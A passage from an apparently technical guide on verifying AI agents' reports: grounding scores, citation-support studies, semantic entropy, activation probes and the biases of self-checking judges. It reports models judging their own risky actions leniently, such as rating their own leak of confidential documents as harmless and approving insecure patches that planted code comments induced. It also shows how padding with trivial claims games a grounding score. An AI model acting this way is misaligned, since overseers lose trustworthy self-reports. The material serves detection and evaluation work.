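| $G$ | Grounded claims, which the evidence supports |
| $U$ | Ungrounded claims, for which the evidence is missing |
| $X$ | Contradicted claims |
| $K$ | Complementary claims, which add another valid view without repeating or contradicting a grounded claim |
| $W$ | The sum of the weights of the claims in a group |
| $\rho$ | The contradiction penalty, from 0 to 1, with a default of 0.5 |

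The weight depends on the type of evidence behind the claim. By default, a claim that matches a tool's output has a weight of 1.00, a claim about something the evidence does not contain has 0.70, and an inference has 0.60. The resulting score selects one of three actions:

| Score | Action | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or more | Proceed | The agent delivers the report unchanged |
| 0.65 to just under 0.80 | Regenerate | The agent rewrites the summary from the same evidence |
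| Below 0.65 | Replan | The agent revises its plan and gathers more evidence |

The agent can replan twice by default. If the score is still too low, the agent delivers the report with a warning that its quality is degraded.

In the worked report, claims 3, 4 and 8 are grounded, and the log contradicts claims 1 and 2. Claims 5, 6 and 7 count as ungrounded, with claim 7 treated as a single claim for simplicity. With equal weights, the score is 3/8, or 0.375, when $\rho = 1$, and 3/6, or 0.5, when $\rho = 0$. The default, $\rho = 0.5$, gives 3/7, or about 0.43.

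All these scores lead to replanning, the action that takes the most work. The agent could correct most of the report without any new evidence. It could change claim 1 to "I reviewed 9 of the 12 files", report the two failed tests, and delete claims 5, 6 and 7. The score measures how much of the report is unsupported, but it doesn't show whether the agent needs to do more research or only revise the text.

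Oddly, the formula also never penalizes a contradicted claim more than an ungrounded claim of the same weight, because $\rho$ can't exceed 1, and by default the penalty is half as large. If guide A had contradicted claim 5 instead of leaving it unaddressed, the default score would have risen from 0.43 to 0.46. The type weights can also reduce the penalty, since an ungrounded claim labelled as an inference adds only 0.60 to the denominator.

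A more serious problem is that easy claims can inflate the score. Suppose the agent adds 18 trivial supported claims to the worked report, such as the names of files it read. Even at $\rho = 1$, the score becomes 21/26, or 0.81, and the report passes with every unsupported claim still in it. At the default penalty, 13 trivial claims are enough, because 16/20 is exactly 0.80. The plain fraction has the same weakness. Padding doesn't change the number of unsupported claims, which stays at five, so the agent should give that number along with the score.

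### What the FEVER tests show about GSAR

Kamelhar tested GSAR on FEVER claims with four language models as judges. In some tests, the judge scored one claim at a time. In others, a model wrote a short summary with at least one supported claim, one plausible inference and one confident claim that went beyond the evidence, and the judge scored the summary.

The contradiction penalty worked as intended. In tests of 1,000 single claims, setting $\rho$ to 0 raised the average score by 0.045 to 0.058, depending on the judge, although the judges identified just as many contradictions as before. However, of the claims that FEVER labels as refuted, the judges placed only 31% to 37% in the contradicted group. Kamelhar points out that they could also place such claims in the ungrounded group, which still lowers the score.

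The complementary group caused a bigger problem. In a test of 200 single claims, Claude Opus 4.7 put 44% of the claims labeled "not enough info" in FEVER into this group. A report whose only claim is complementary scores 1, so GSAR would pass claims that human annotators had found no evidence to confirm or refute. Moving the complementary claims to the ungrounded group cut passes from 100 to 18. Kamelhar presents this drop as proof of the group's value, but many of the lost passes may have been wrong to begin with.

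The choice of judge mattered more than the formula. In the tests of 1,000 summaries, 63% passed when GPT-5.4 was the judge and only 12% when Claude Opus 4.7 was. Every summary was meant to contain an unsupported claim, so with GPT-5.4 as the judge, hundreds would have gone out with that claim unchanged.

Kamelhar had Opus 4.7, rather than a person, grade 50 single-claim results and 50 summaries that GPT-5.4 had judged, then compared Opus's grades with the GSAR scores. The rank correlation was 0.53 for the single claims but −0.24 for the summaries. The sample is small enough that the true correlation for summaries could be zero, but either way there is no evidence that a higher score meant a better summary. One reason is that GPT-5.4 often accepted statements such as "the passages do not mention X" as grounded, which raised the scores of summaries that also contained invented claims.

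The search index may also have distorted the tests, because it contained both the claims and the Wikipedia evidence. A search for evidence could return the claim being tested, and Kamelhar doesn't describe a filter to prevent this.

### How often citations support the claims

Onweller and colleagues tested how well citations supported the claims in reports that 14 models wrote on 130 research questions. For each claim and its citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. For all 11 frontier models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

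| Model | Links that worked | Relevant pages | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who opens the link and sees the right topic has learned little about whether the page supports the claim. The three open-weight models did even worse, producing a cited report for only 17% to 40% of the questions, and the pages they cited supported 24% to 51% of the claims.

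Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, supported claims | Claude Opus 4.6, supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Link and relevance scores stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts as the number of sources grows. The results fit that explanation, but an agent with more tool calls may also write longer reports with more specific claims, which are harder to support. Onweller and colleagues don't report the number of citations at each setting, so the last drop for GPT-5.4, from 37% to 17%, may be partly due to chance.

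### Could the check exaggerate the failures?

Supported claims could fail this test for several reasons. The judge failed a claim if the evidence was absent or uncertain, and it considered each citation separately, so a claim that needed two sources could fail against both. The parser also assigned some citations to sentences they may not have been meant to cover.

Shortened source text is another possible cause. Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters for the relevance check. They don't mention doing this for the support check, but if they did, the judge would have missed any evidence further down the page. That would produce the same pattern as in the results, since the start of a page usually shows its topic but not every detail.

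*Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) describes another comparison distorted by this kind of cut. The scoring program kept only the first 1,500 characters of each cited passage, which affected 128 of the 132 cited claims from one system but none of the 241 from another, which cited shorter passages. The researchers found the error during a human check and rescored the claims with the full text.

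The results limit how much these problems can explain. Suppose the judge wrongly rejected a share $f$ of supported claims, for any reason. Even if every claim were supported, only $1 - f$ of them would pass. Claude Opus 4.5's pass rate was 76.8%, so $f$ can't have been much above 23% for its claims. If the same $f$ applied to GPT-5.4, then at most 0.477/0.768, or 62%, of its cited claims were supported. False rejections could therefore explain some of GPT-5.4's failures, but probably not most of them. They could explain more if GPT-5.4 cited longer pages or combined several sources more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

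An agent can avoid the truncation problem by recording whether the judge received the whole page. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) recommends rereading with a larger window after a truncation warning, rather than rejecting the claim. The warning shows only that the software cut some text, which may not have included the evidence.

Later tests with different methods also found many unsupported citations. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three leading open-source multi-agent research systems in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*. They took the page text from the systems' logs. The cited sources supported 58.7% of the claims that needed a citation in Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in MS-Agent and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit.

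These failures had different causes. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on the small model gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the errors were content that the agent's input didn't support, often a precise statistic attached to a real source. In AI-Q, only about 31% of the errors were unsupported content, and most of the others were citation mistakes, such as a missing source for a claim that the agent's input supported. Some of MS-Agent's citations pointed to the system's own notes instead of web pages. A low support score can therefore reflect citation mistakes as well as invented content. The exact percentages are uncertain because Hirsch and colleagues' automatic labels matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences.

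They also told AI-Q's main agent not to use information without a citation. Support rose from 64.5% to 69.6% on 50 questions, and replacing the other agents' notes with extracts from the original pages had almost the same effect. Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

Newer models do not consistently hallucinate less, even on the simpler task of summarising a given document. Hobbs and Hinson cite Vectara's October 2026 leaderboard, where the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates ranging from 6.5% to 19.2%. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

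### Where checks of support go wrong

Checkers can mistake a shared topic for support. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, trace part of the problem to search systems that rank documents by similarity. A search for "treatment X reduces symptom Y" returns papers that mention both, including papers that found no benefit. A weak checker can repeat the error. When Rao, Han and Callison-Burch trained a version of their classifier with a simple reward for correct verdicts, it tended to accept claims that reused phrases from the document. To reduce this risk, the agent can require the judge to quote the sentence that states the relationship, then use software to confirm that the quotation appears in the document. Claim 5 would fail this test because no sentence in guide A links five retries to outages.

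Partial support is harder to notice because most of the claim is right. In one LLM-AggreFact dataset, which pairs news articles with summaries of several sentences, decision model A caught only 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries. Hobbs and Hinson's combined checker caught 33, partly because it processed the summaries one sentence at a time. Typical errors in the summaries were a wrong time or quantity, or two sides of a dispute swapped.

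Some claims need more than one source. Claim 8, "The limit should be lowered to three", depends on both the current setting in the code and the advice in guide A, so a checker that considers one source at a time will reject it. The checker should collect all the relevant passages and test whether together they support the claim. Hirsch and colleagues do this, then repeat the test using only the passages that the sentence cites. If the claim passes with all the passages but fails with only the cited ones, the agent has left out a citation and can add it.

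A checker can also miss support for a claim when the source loses its formatting. In *AtomCite* (2026), a checker that used plain text extracted from document images wrongly flagged 44% to 49% of supported claims, mainly because the extraction lost table columns. A checker that saw the page image could verify such claims, so an agent that reads tables should keep the original layout in its log. Claims about a whole document also caused errors, because the agent had cited only one page.

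A claim can get a high grounding score even if its source is wrong. Circular evidence, where the apparent source is something the agent wrote, can also inflate the score. In one chain that Hirsch and colleagues traced, a search agent invented a claim, a second agent copied it into its notes, and the main agent put it in the report. A check against the notes would pass the claim, so the checker has to trace it back to the original page, as VeriTrail does. Several websites may also repeat one original report, which makes a claim look better supported than it is. Hobbs and Hinson's checker counts evidence with a shared origin only once. An agent can also avoid double counting by following each page's references back to the original report and citing that instead.

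## Signals from the model itself when there is no evidence to consult

A grounding score needs a text to compare with the claim. Suppose the agent in the worked report adds "The payment provider opened in 2011" without a citation or a search. The best remedy is to search for evidence, but a long report may contain dozens of such claims. The model's own signals can help an agent with a limited budget decide which to look up first.

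### Agreement across repeated samples

A language model chooses its tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. These answers should mostly agree if the model has learned the fact well, and vary more if it is guessing.

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023), by Manakul, Liusie and Gales, turns this idea into a check that needs only the model's text. The agent repeats the original prompt and collects $N$ new responses, 20 in the original tests. In one version of the method, a language model then decides whether each new response supports a given sentence from the first one. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and an unclear verdict as 0.5. The score for sentence $i$ is the average of these values:

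$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

If 14 of the 20 responses support the opening date and 6 don't, the score is 0.3. Higher scores are more suspicious.

A whole report is awkward to resample, because the new versions may never mention when the provider opened. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, avoid this by asking about one claim at a time. A language model writes questions that the claim could answer, and the original model answers each question several times. Another model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each entails the other in the context of the question. If $P(C_i \mid x)$ is the probability that an answer to question $x$ falls into group $C_i$, the semantic entropy is

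$$SE(x) = -\sum_i P(C_i \mid x) \ln P(C_i \mid x)$$

The standard version estimates these probabilities from the model's token probabilities. A discrete version uses the share of answers in each group, so it needs only the text of the answers.

For example, the agent asks five times when the payment provider opened and gets "2011", "It opened in 2011", "The company dates from 2011", "2013" and "In 2009". The first three answers mean the same thing, so the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2:

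$$SE = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.95$$

The result would be 0 if all five answers agreed and 1.61 if they all differed. A method that compared exact wording would also give 1.61 here, because no two answers use the same words. The agent scores a claim by averaging the entropy over all its questions about that claim.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six older open models on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning. The discrete version did about as well as the standard one. But the grouping step can cause false alarms. In one case, some answers dated a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998, so the method put them in different groups and flagged a correct answer.

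### When every sample repeats the same error

Semantic entropy is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. It doesn't help when a model has learned something false and repeats it every time.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They took 15 extra samples for each question and called a wrong answer self-consistent if every sample had the same meaning. They then tested detectors separately on these errors and on errors that varied across samples. The table gives the detectors' AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

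| Signal | Errors that varied | Same error every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Probability assigned to "true" | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe of internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Part of the drop for semantic entropy follows from how self-consistent errors are defined. They never vary between samples, while some correct answers do, so the correct answers can look more suspicious. But the other signals also weakened, even though they weren't used to select the errors. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, so resampling misses a larger share of their errors.

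Popular misconceptions are a typical case of errors that a model repeats across samples. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for five-sample semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. Models also repeat errors in code. In an example from *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026), Qwen3-8B wrote three programs that worked through a list in different ways but all left out its final element. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), four models attempted 50 coding tasks. Llama 4 settled on a consistent but wrong fix in 33 of them, and GPT-5 did so in 19.

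Reasoning before answering makes errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Each model answered every problem eight times in each mode. If $n$ of the answers to a problem are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer $a$, the chance that two wrong answers coincide is

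$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

With four wrong answers, three of them identical, $C$ is 6/12, or 0.5. Reasoning raised the average $C$ in all ten comparisons (two models on five benchmarks), typically by about 0.13. The increase also appeared when Althoubi compared only problems that both modes got wrong at least twice.

Reasoning also made errors much rarer. The share of problems where fewer than half of the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14%. But the errors a reasoning agent still makes look more like correct answers.

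Rewording the question is another way to test agreement, with similar limits. *Behavioural Self-Monitoring for Autonomous Earth Observation Agents* (Mousist, 2026) tested a satellite-image model with six differently worded prompts and a monitor that raised an alarm when disagreement between the answers built up over time. As artificial stripes degraded the images, the monitor raised an alarm for ice and snow, where the average error rose from 2.7 to 20.3 percentage points, but not for clouds, where it rose from 12.8 to 15.0 points.

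### Runs of fabrication

Fabrications also tend to come in runs. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had models write long factual answers from memory and had Claude check each claim by searching the web. The table compares the first fabrication in a run with those directly after it.

| Qwen3 model | Entropy, first fabrication | Entropy, later ones | Drop | First fabrications | Later ones |
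|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 28% | 763 | 4,588 |
| 1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 31% | 737 | 2,754 |
| 4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 34% | 708 | 2,110 |
| 8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 34% | 650 | 1,448 |

Semantic entropy was lower on the later fabrications, which made up 79% of the total. Chakrabarti attributes this to the model building on its own text. For example, a model inventing a study of payment outages may be uncertain when it writes the study's name, but once the name is in the text, it can add an invented sample size or finding with less uncertainty. In the 8B model, a claim was 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one, compared with 1.08 times in the 0.6B model.

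We can't tell from the drop in entropy alone how many more fabrications a detector would miss, because that also depends on the entropy of supported claims in the same parts of the text. Chakrabarti leaves a direct test of detectors to later work. The models were also small, wrote without sources and had their reasoning switched off, so the size of the effect in a search agent is unknown. Still, an agent that finds one invented detail has good reason to check the claims that follow it, even if their scores don't flag them.

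### Confidence the model states or assigns

An agent can also prompt the model for its confidence. The model may output a number, such as 90%, or the software may read the probability the model assigns to the word "true".

Farquhar and colleagues tested a version in which the model receives several of its own sampled answers, then its main answer, and labels the main answer "(a) True" or "(b) False". The probability of "a" is the confidence score. Even with up to 20 solved examples in the prompt, the average AUROC was 0.698, well below that of semantic entropy. The method seemed to improve with model size, so the gap may be smaller for current models.

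The wording of the question can change how often a model rejects its own claims. In *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT about individual claims from its biographies in three ways. They asked whether the claim was true, turned it into a question with a proposed answer, or did the same but added the option "None of the above". The first two gave similar results. The extra option raised the false-alarm rate and hardly lowered the miss rate, since the model rejected many supported claims that it had previously accepted but almost no additional unsupported ones. Tu and colleagues still prefer this version because it reveals doubts about what the model knows.

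They also found more unsupported claims towards the end of long texts, although several models judged their own claims about equally well throughout. Stable self-assessment is therefore not evidence that later paragraphs are as reliable as earlier ones.

Recording the probability of the words in the original answer takes almost no extra computation, but that probability depends on the choice of phrasing as well as uncertainty about the fact. For the 8B model in Althoubi's tests, higher probability went with correct answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on. Stated confidence has similar problems. Althoubi cites a finding that step-by-step reasoning raises a model's confidence more when the answer is wrong than when it is right. An agent shouldn't treat "90% sure" as a 90% chance of being correct without first checking such statements against labelled results.

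### Probes that read the model's activations

As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations or a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict something from these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the hidden state $h$ by learned weights $w$, adds a constant $b$ and uses the function $\sigma$ to convert the result to a number between 0 and 1:

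$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) describes how software can read a probe either before the model answers, to predict whether the answer will be wrong, or afterwards.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. They collected long answers on topics including biography, science and court cases, with some prompts designed to elicit citations. Claude 4 Sonnet marked the names, dates and similar details in each answer, searched the web for evidence, and labeled each detail by whether the evidence supported it. They trained the probes to predict these labels token by token.

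Only part of a detail may be wrong, such as the last two digits in "born in 2002". The training therefore rewards a probe for giving a high score to at least one token of an invented detail, and requires low scores on every token of a supported one. The detail's final score is its highest token score.

Obeso and colleagues also trained a stronger version with adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. The percentages are the shares of errors caught at a 10% false-alarm rate.

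| Text | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 (39%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.90 (72%) |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 (26%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.91 (71%) |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 (55%) | 0.95 (86%) | 0.98 (95%) |
| Mathematics | 0.79 (40%) | 0.86 (69%) | 0.88 (65%) |

The training data contained neither the medical prompts nor the mathematics problems. If a report contained 1,000 names, dates and citations, 100 of them invented, the stronger probe would catch about 72 of the invented ones and wrongly flag about 90 of the real ones, so fewer than half of its flags would be correct.

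Labelling errors limit both the training and the testing of the probes. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in text from Wikipedia, their labelling system found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. They consider the probes too unreliable for practical use. In one experiment, the software stopped an answer whenever a probe's score passed a threshold, but when this reduced errors meaningfully, about half of the correct answers were lost too.

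The probes also focus on invented details, not on false connections between real ones. Claim 5 of the worked report, "Five retries cause most outages [A]", contains no invented name or date, so the probes could easily miss it.

### How well probes carry over to new subjects

Linear probes are often good enough. In tests on 12 combinations of model and dataset, *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found that a more complex classifier never improved AUROC by more than about 0.01. The linear probes scored 0.904 to 0.925 on TruthfulQA, where repeated sampling does poorly.

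Such scores can fall sharply on different material. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers on the activity of individual neurons in five small open models, each on one of six subjects. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the same subject and 0.563 on the others. For finding security flaws in code, it was 0.585 even when the classifiers were trained and tested on that subject. The tasks also included judging the tone of financial news and the morality of actions, so the classifiers were predicting very different kinds of wrong answers.

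A probe's score can also depend on where the text came from. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) describes a probe that scored 0.943 on constructed pairs of examples. The same direction in the activations scored 0.477, no better than chance, on text that models had written themselves. A high score on constructed examples is therefore weak evidence that a probe will work on an agent's reports.

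The medical results from Obeso and colleagues look much better, probably because their training answers covered many topics and were long and factual, like the medical ones. When they trained only on short trivia answers, the AUROC on long text was about 0.10 lower than when they trained on long examples. For a research agent, the safest training data would be labelled reports from that agent on its usual subjects.

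### Why certainty is not support

A claim's support depends on the evidence, while agreement and confidence depend on the model. The two can come apart in both directions.

| | Evidence available | No evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers agree | "The guide recommends at most three retries", with the guide in the prompt | "Paris is the capital of France", without a source; a popular misconception |
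| The model's answers vary | "The client retries five times", asked without the file | An invented opening date |

A check for support has to establish whether a source backs an answer, but these signals show only how consistently the model gives that answer. The model answers consistently about Paris without any source, while its answers about the retry setting vary if it hasn't read the file.

An agent's own notes can also create false agreement. If the notes contain "the timeout is safe", the model may repeat it in all 20 samples, even if no step tested the timeout.

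Probes can come closer to measuring support if they are trained on labels that reflect it. Obeso and colleagues labeled a detail as invented when a web search found contrary evidence or too little information about it. Their probes therefore learned, in part, to predict whether the web contains support for a detail, but this doesn't establish that the agent read any of that support.

### Cost and access

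The choice between these signals often depends on what the model's provider allows.

| Signal | Extra work | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 10 to 20 new responses, plus comparisons | Text only |
| Discrete semantic entropy | Several answers per question, plus grouping | Text only |
| Standard semantic entropy | The same | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | One short question per claim | Text only |
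| Probability of "true" | One question, often after several samples | Token probabilities |
| Linear probe | Almost none after training | The model's activations |
| Probe with adapters | Almost none after training | The model's weights |
| Probe on a second model | One pass through that model | An open second model |

In *LatentAudit*, Yu, Xing and Han (2026) timed several methods on medical questions. With ten samples, SelfCheckGPT took about 28.5 seconds per question and reached an AUROC of 0.871 on Llama 3 8B. A linear probe took about 1.5 milliseconds and reached 0.882. A GPT-4o judge that could see the evidence took 5.3 seconds and reached 0.948, so resampling was slower and less accurate than reading the source. Longer reports also require more sampling. An agent that asks three questions about each of 100 claims, with three new answers per question, needs 900 extra answers.

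Reading a model's own activations normally requires open weights, which rules out the leading commercial models. *Grounding Probes* (2026) instead feeds the text a model has written to a second, open "observer" model and applies probes to the observer, so the method also works on text from closed models. Without retraining, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.837 to 0.943 on a separate set of question-answering examples, but they did less well on dialogue and summaries. Each probe works only with its own observer. Preparing a probe for a new observer takes less than an hour on a single data-centre chip, plus a search for the best layer if the model's design is unfamiliar.

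## Who should run the check: the same model, a fresh context or another model

Many of the checks described so far need a language model for at least one step, such as judging whether guide A supports claim 5. The agent can do that step itself as it writes, or pass the claim to a checker that has never seen the conversation.

| Checker | What it sees | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, in the same reply | The whole conversation | A few more sentences of output |
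| The same model, in a later turn | The whole conversation, with the report as its own earlier message | One short request |
| The same model, in a fresh context | Only the claims and evidence the harness passes on | Processing that text from the start |
| A different model | The same selected text | The same, at the other model's price |
| Ordinary code | Log entries, status codes and exact text | Almost nothing per check, but someone has to write the rules |

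Running the check in a later turn of the same conversation takes little processing because the software can reuse stored computation. A fresh context can't reuse it, but usually has less text to process. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, puts a typical working session at more than 50,000 tokens and the text it produces at 5,000 or fewer. A check for support also needs the cited pages, which can add back much of the difference.

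### The same action, judged as the model's own

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 10 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judge the same action differently when it appears in a message marked as their own. The paper compared three formats. In the baseline, a new conversation showed the action in the user's message, for example as "a proposed code patch". In the later-turn format, the action was the model's own previous message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and rated it in one reply.

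In the test of code correctness, the models wrote patches for real software problems that a weaker model had failed to solve. They also rated each patch on a ten-point scale. Khullar and colleagues then ran the projects' own tests to see which patches worked.

| Where the model rated the patch | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 | 1% |
| Later turn | 0.92 | 8% |
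| Same reply | 0.89 | 11% |

Each pair in the last column has one working patch and one failing patch, and a tie counts as half an error. The figures come from one example, not an average of the 10 models. According to the chart's caption, GPT-5 rated its own patches, but part of the text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the rater. Ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones. An equal rise in all the ratings would have left the order of the patches and the AUROC unchanged.

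Models also tended to judge risk more leniently when an action appeared to be their own. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in code files that led the models to write insecure patches, then asked the models whether to approve them. In one setting, approval was five times as likely when the patch appeared as the model's own work. In a simulation of office email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak was its own action. The opposite shift, with the model's own action rated as riskier, was 5 to 10 times less common.

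Stating who wrote the patch had little effect by itself. When the patch stayed in the user's message, changing whether the prompt attributed it to the same model, another model or nobody typically changed ratings by less than half a point out of 10.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, did find an effect from labels alone. Ten models used a seven-point scale to rate sets of story ideas labeled either "your own selection" or "another language model". All ten gave higher ratings under the first label, by about 0.4 points on average, regardless of who had made the selection. That is about 7% of the scale, so the two results differ less than they seem to. Story ideas have no right answer, which may leave more room for a label to sway the rating. A checker rarely needs to know who wrote a claim, so the harness can leave the author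 out.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the risk of code and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. Longer reasoning weakened it in some cases, perhaps because the text before the rating then looked less like the model's original work.

### Why fixed examples overrate a self-monitor

Developers usually test a self-check by collecting good and bad outputs, labelling them and reusing them for every model, so most of the outputs come from other models or from people. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias was much weaker on such outputs, even when the conversation presented them as the model's own. In the code test, the later-turn format scored 0.99 on another model's patches and 0.92 on the model's own.

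Suppose the developer blocks any patch rated below 5, because failing patches in the fixed set typically score 4. In daily use, the model might rate its own failing patches at 6, and none would be blocked. The developer can't detect this problem with the fixed set alone, so the test has to include outputs that the model has just written, judged in the same format the agent will use.

The effect was still clear on at least one fixed set, 200 prepared computer-use scenarios that none of the tested models had produced. Many of these scenarios involved phishing emails. Khullar and colleagues used simple prompts and short conversations, so the size of the bias after hundreds of tool calls is unknown.

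The studies measured judgements of correctness and risk, not whether evidence supports a factual claim. The closest test used multiple-choice questions, including some on science and mathematics, and found that models rated an answer higher after choosing it. It is reasonable to expect an agent to be similarly lenient when judging whether a source supports one of its claims, but this is an inference. A judge that must quote the supporting sentence may have less room for leniency than one that scores a code patch out of 10.

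### Self-preference: choosing one's own text

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor text it wrote over text from another source. It differs from self-attribution bias, in which a judge rates the same text differently when the context presents that text as its own. A fresh context removes that cue, but the judge may still favor its own style or repeat its own mistakes.

The bias can appear even when the criteria are objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge whether outputs met individual requirements that software could verify, such as passing a unit test. They compared two error rates:

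$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On coding problems, most of the judges had ratios above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but its few errors were heavily concentrated on its own code. On a set of instruction-following tasks, only two of the 12 judges had a ratio clearly above 1.

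Such a ratio may reflect repeated misunderstanding as well as favoritism, because a model that misreads a problem when writing code may misread it again when judging. To separate the two, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, had models judge pairs of answers. When a judge's own answer was the worse one, they replaced it with an equally poor answer from another model and measured how often the judge voted for the replacement. On one set of general questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own worse answers an average vote of 39%, but only 7 percentage points of that was extra support for its own answers.

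About half of the earlier findings that were re-tested lost statistical significance. The paper's introduction attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty on hard questions, but its abstract uses the same figure for something else. Chae and colleagues also found no general self-preference when the story ideas had no labels, after accounting for the quality of the selections and excluding two judges that gave almost everything the same scores.

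*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) likewise found that judges mainly favored their own wrong answers on questions they were bad at. It reports that long reasoning before the verdict reduced this bias. Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence that such reasoning helped, and Pombal and colleagues found no reduction on instruction-following tasks.

### The self-correction blind spot

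A model may also correct an error in someone else's text but leave the same error in its own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, then let the model continue. The blind spot is the share of its correcting ability that the model loses in the second case:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after an error in its own answer}}{\text{accuracy after the same error from the user}}$$

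The blind spot is the relative drop in how often a model reaches the right answer when an error is its own rather than the user's. A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this average by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge to correct the error but didn't use it.

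Tsui traces this blind spot to training data. The typical example in ordinary instruction data contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that mark a change of course, while examples written by reasoning models often contain dozens. Current reasoning agents may therefore have a smaller blind spot. The test also measured whether models corrected errors without being asked, and errors are easier to miss in that case than when a model has been told to look for them.

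Tests with planted errors overstate how much it helps to put the text in a user's message. Tsui tested errors that models had made naturally in mathematics and factual answers and had left uncorrected. When these errors appeared in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Moving text to a fresh context doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks, so a model checking an agent's report also needs the cited page or the log.

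### Moving the check to a fresh context

Khullar and colleagues recommend copying the action and its record into a new conversation, which is how their baseline worked. The gain from a new conversation may be smaller when the checker has to find errors instead of scoring an output. Song tested error finding on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. The same model reviewed them under four conditions.

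| Reviewer | Precision | Planted errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Same conversation, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Fresh context, with the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
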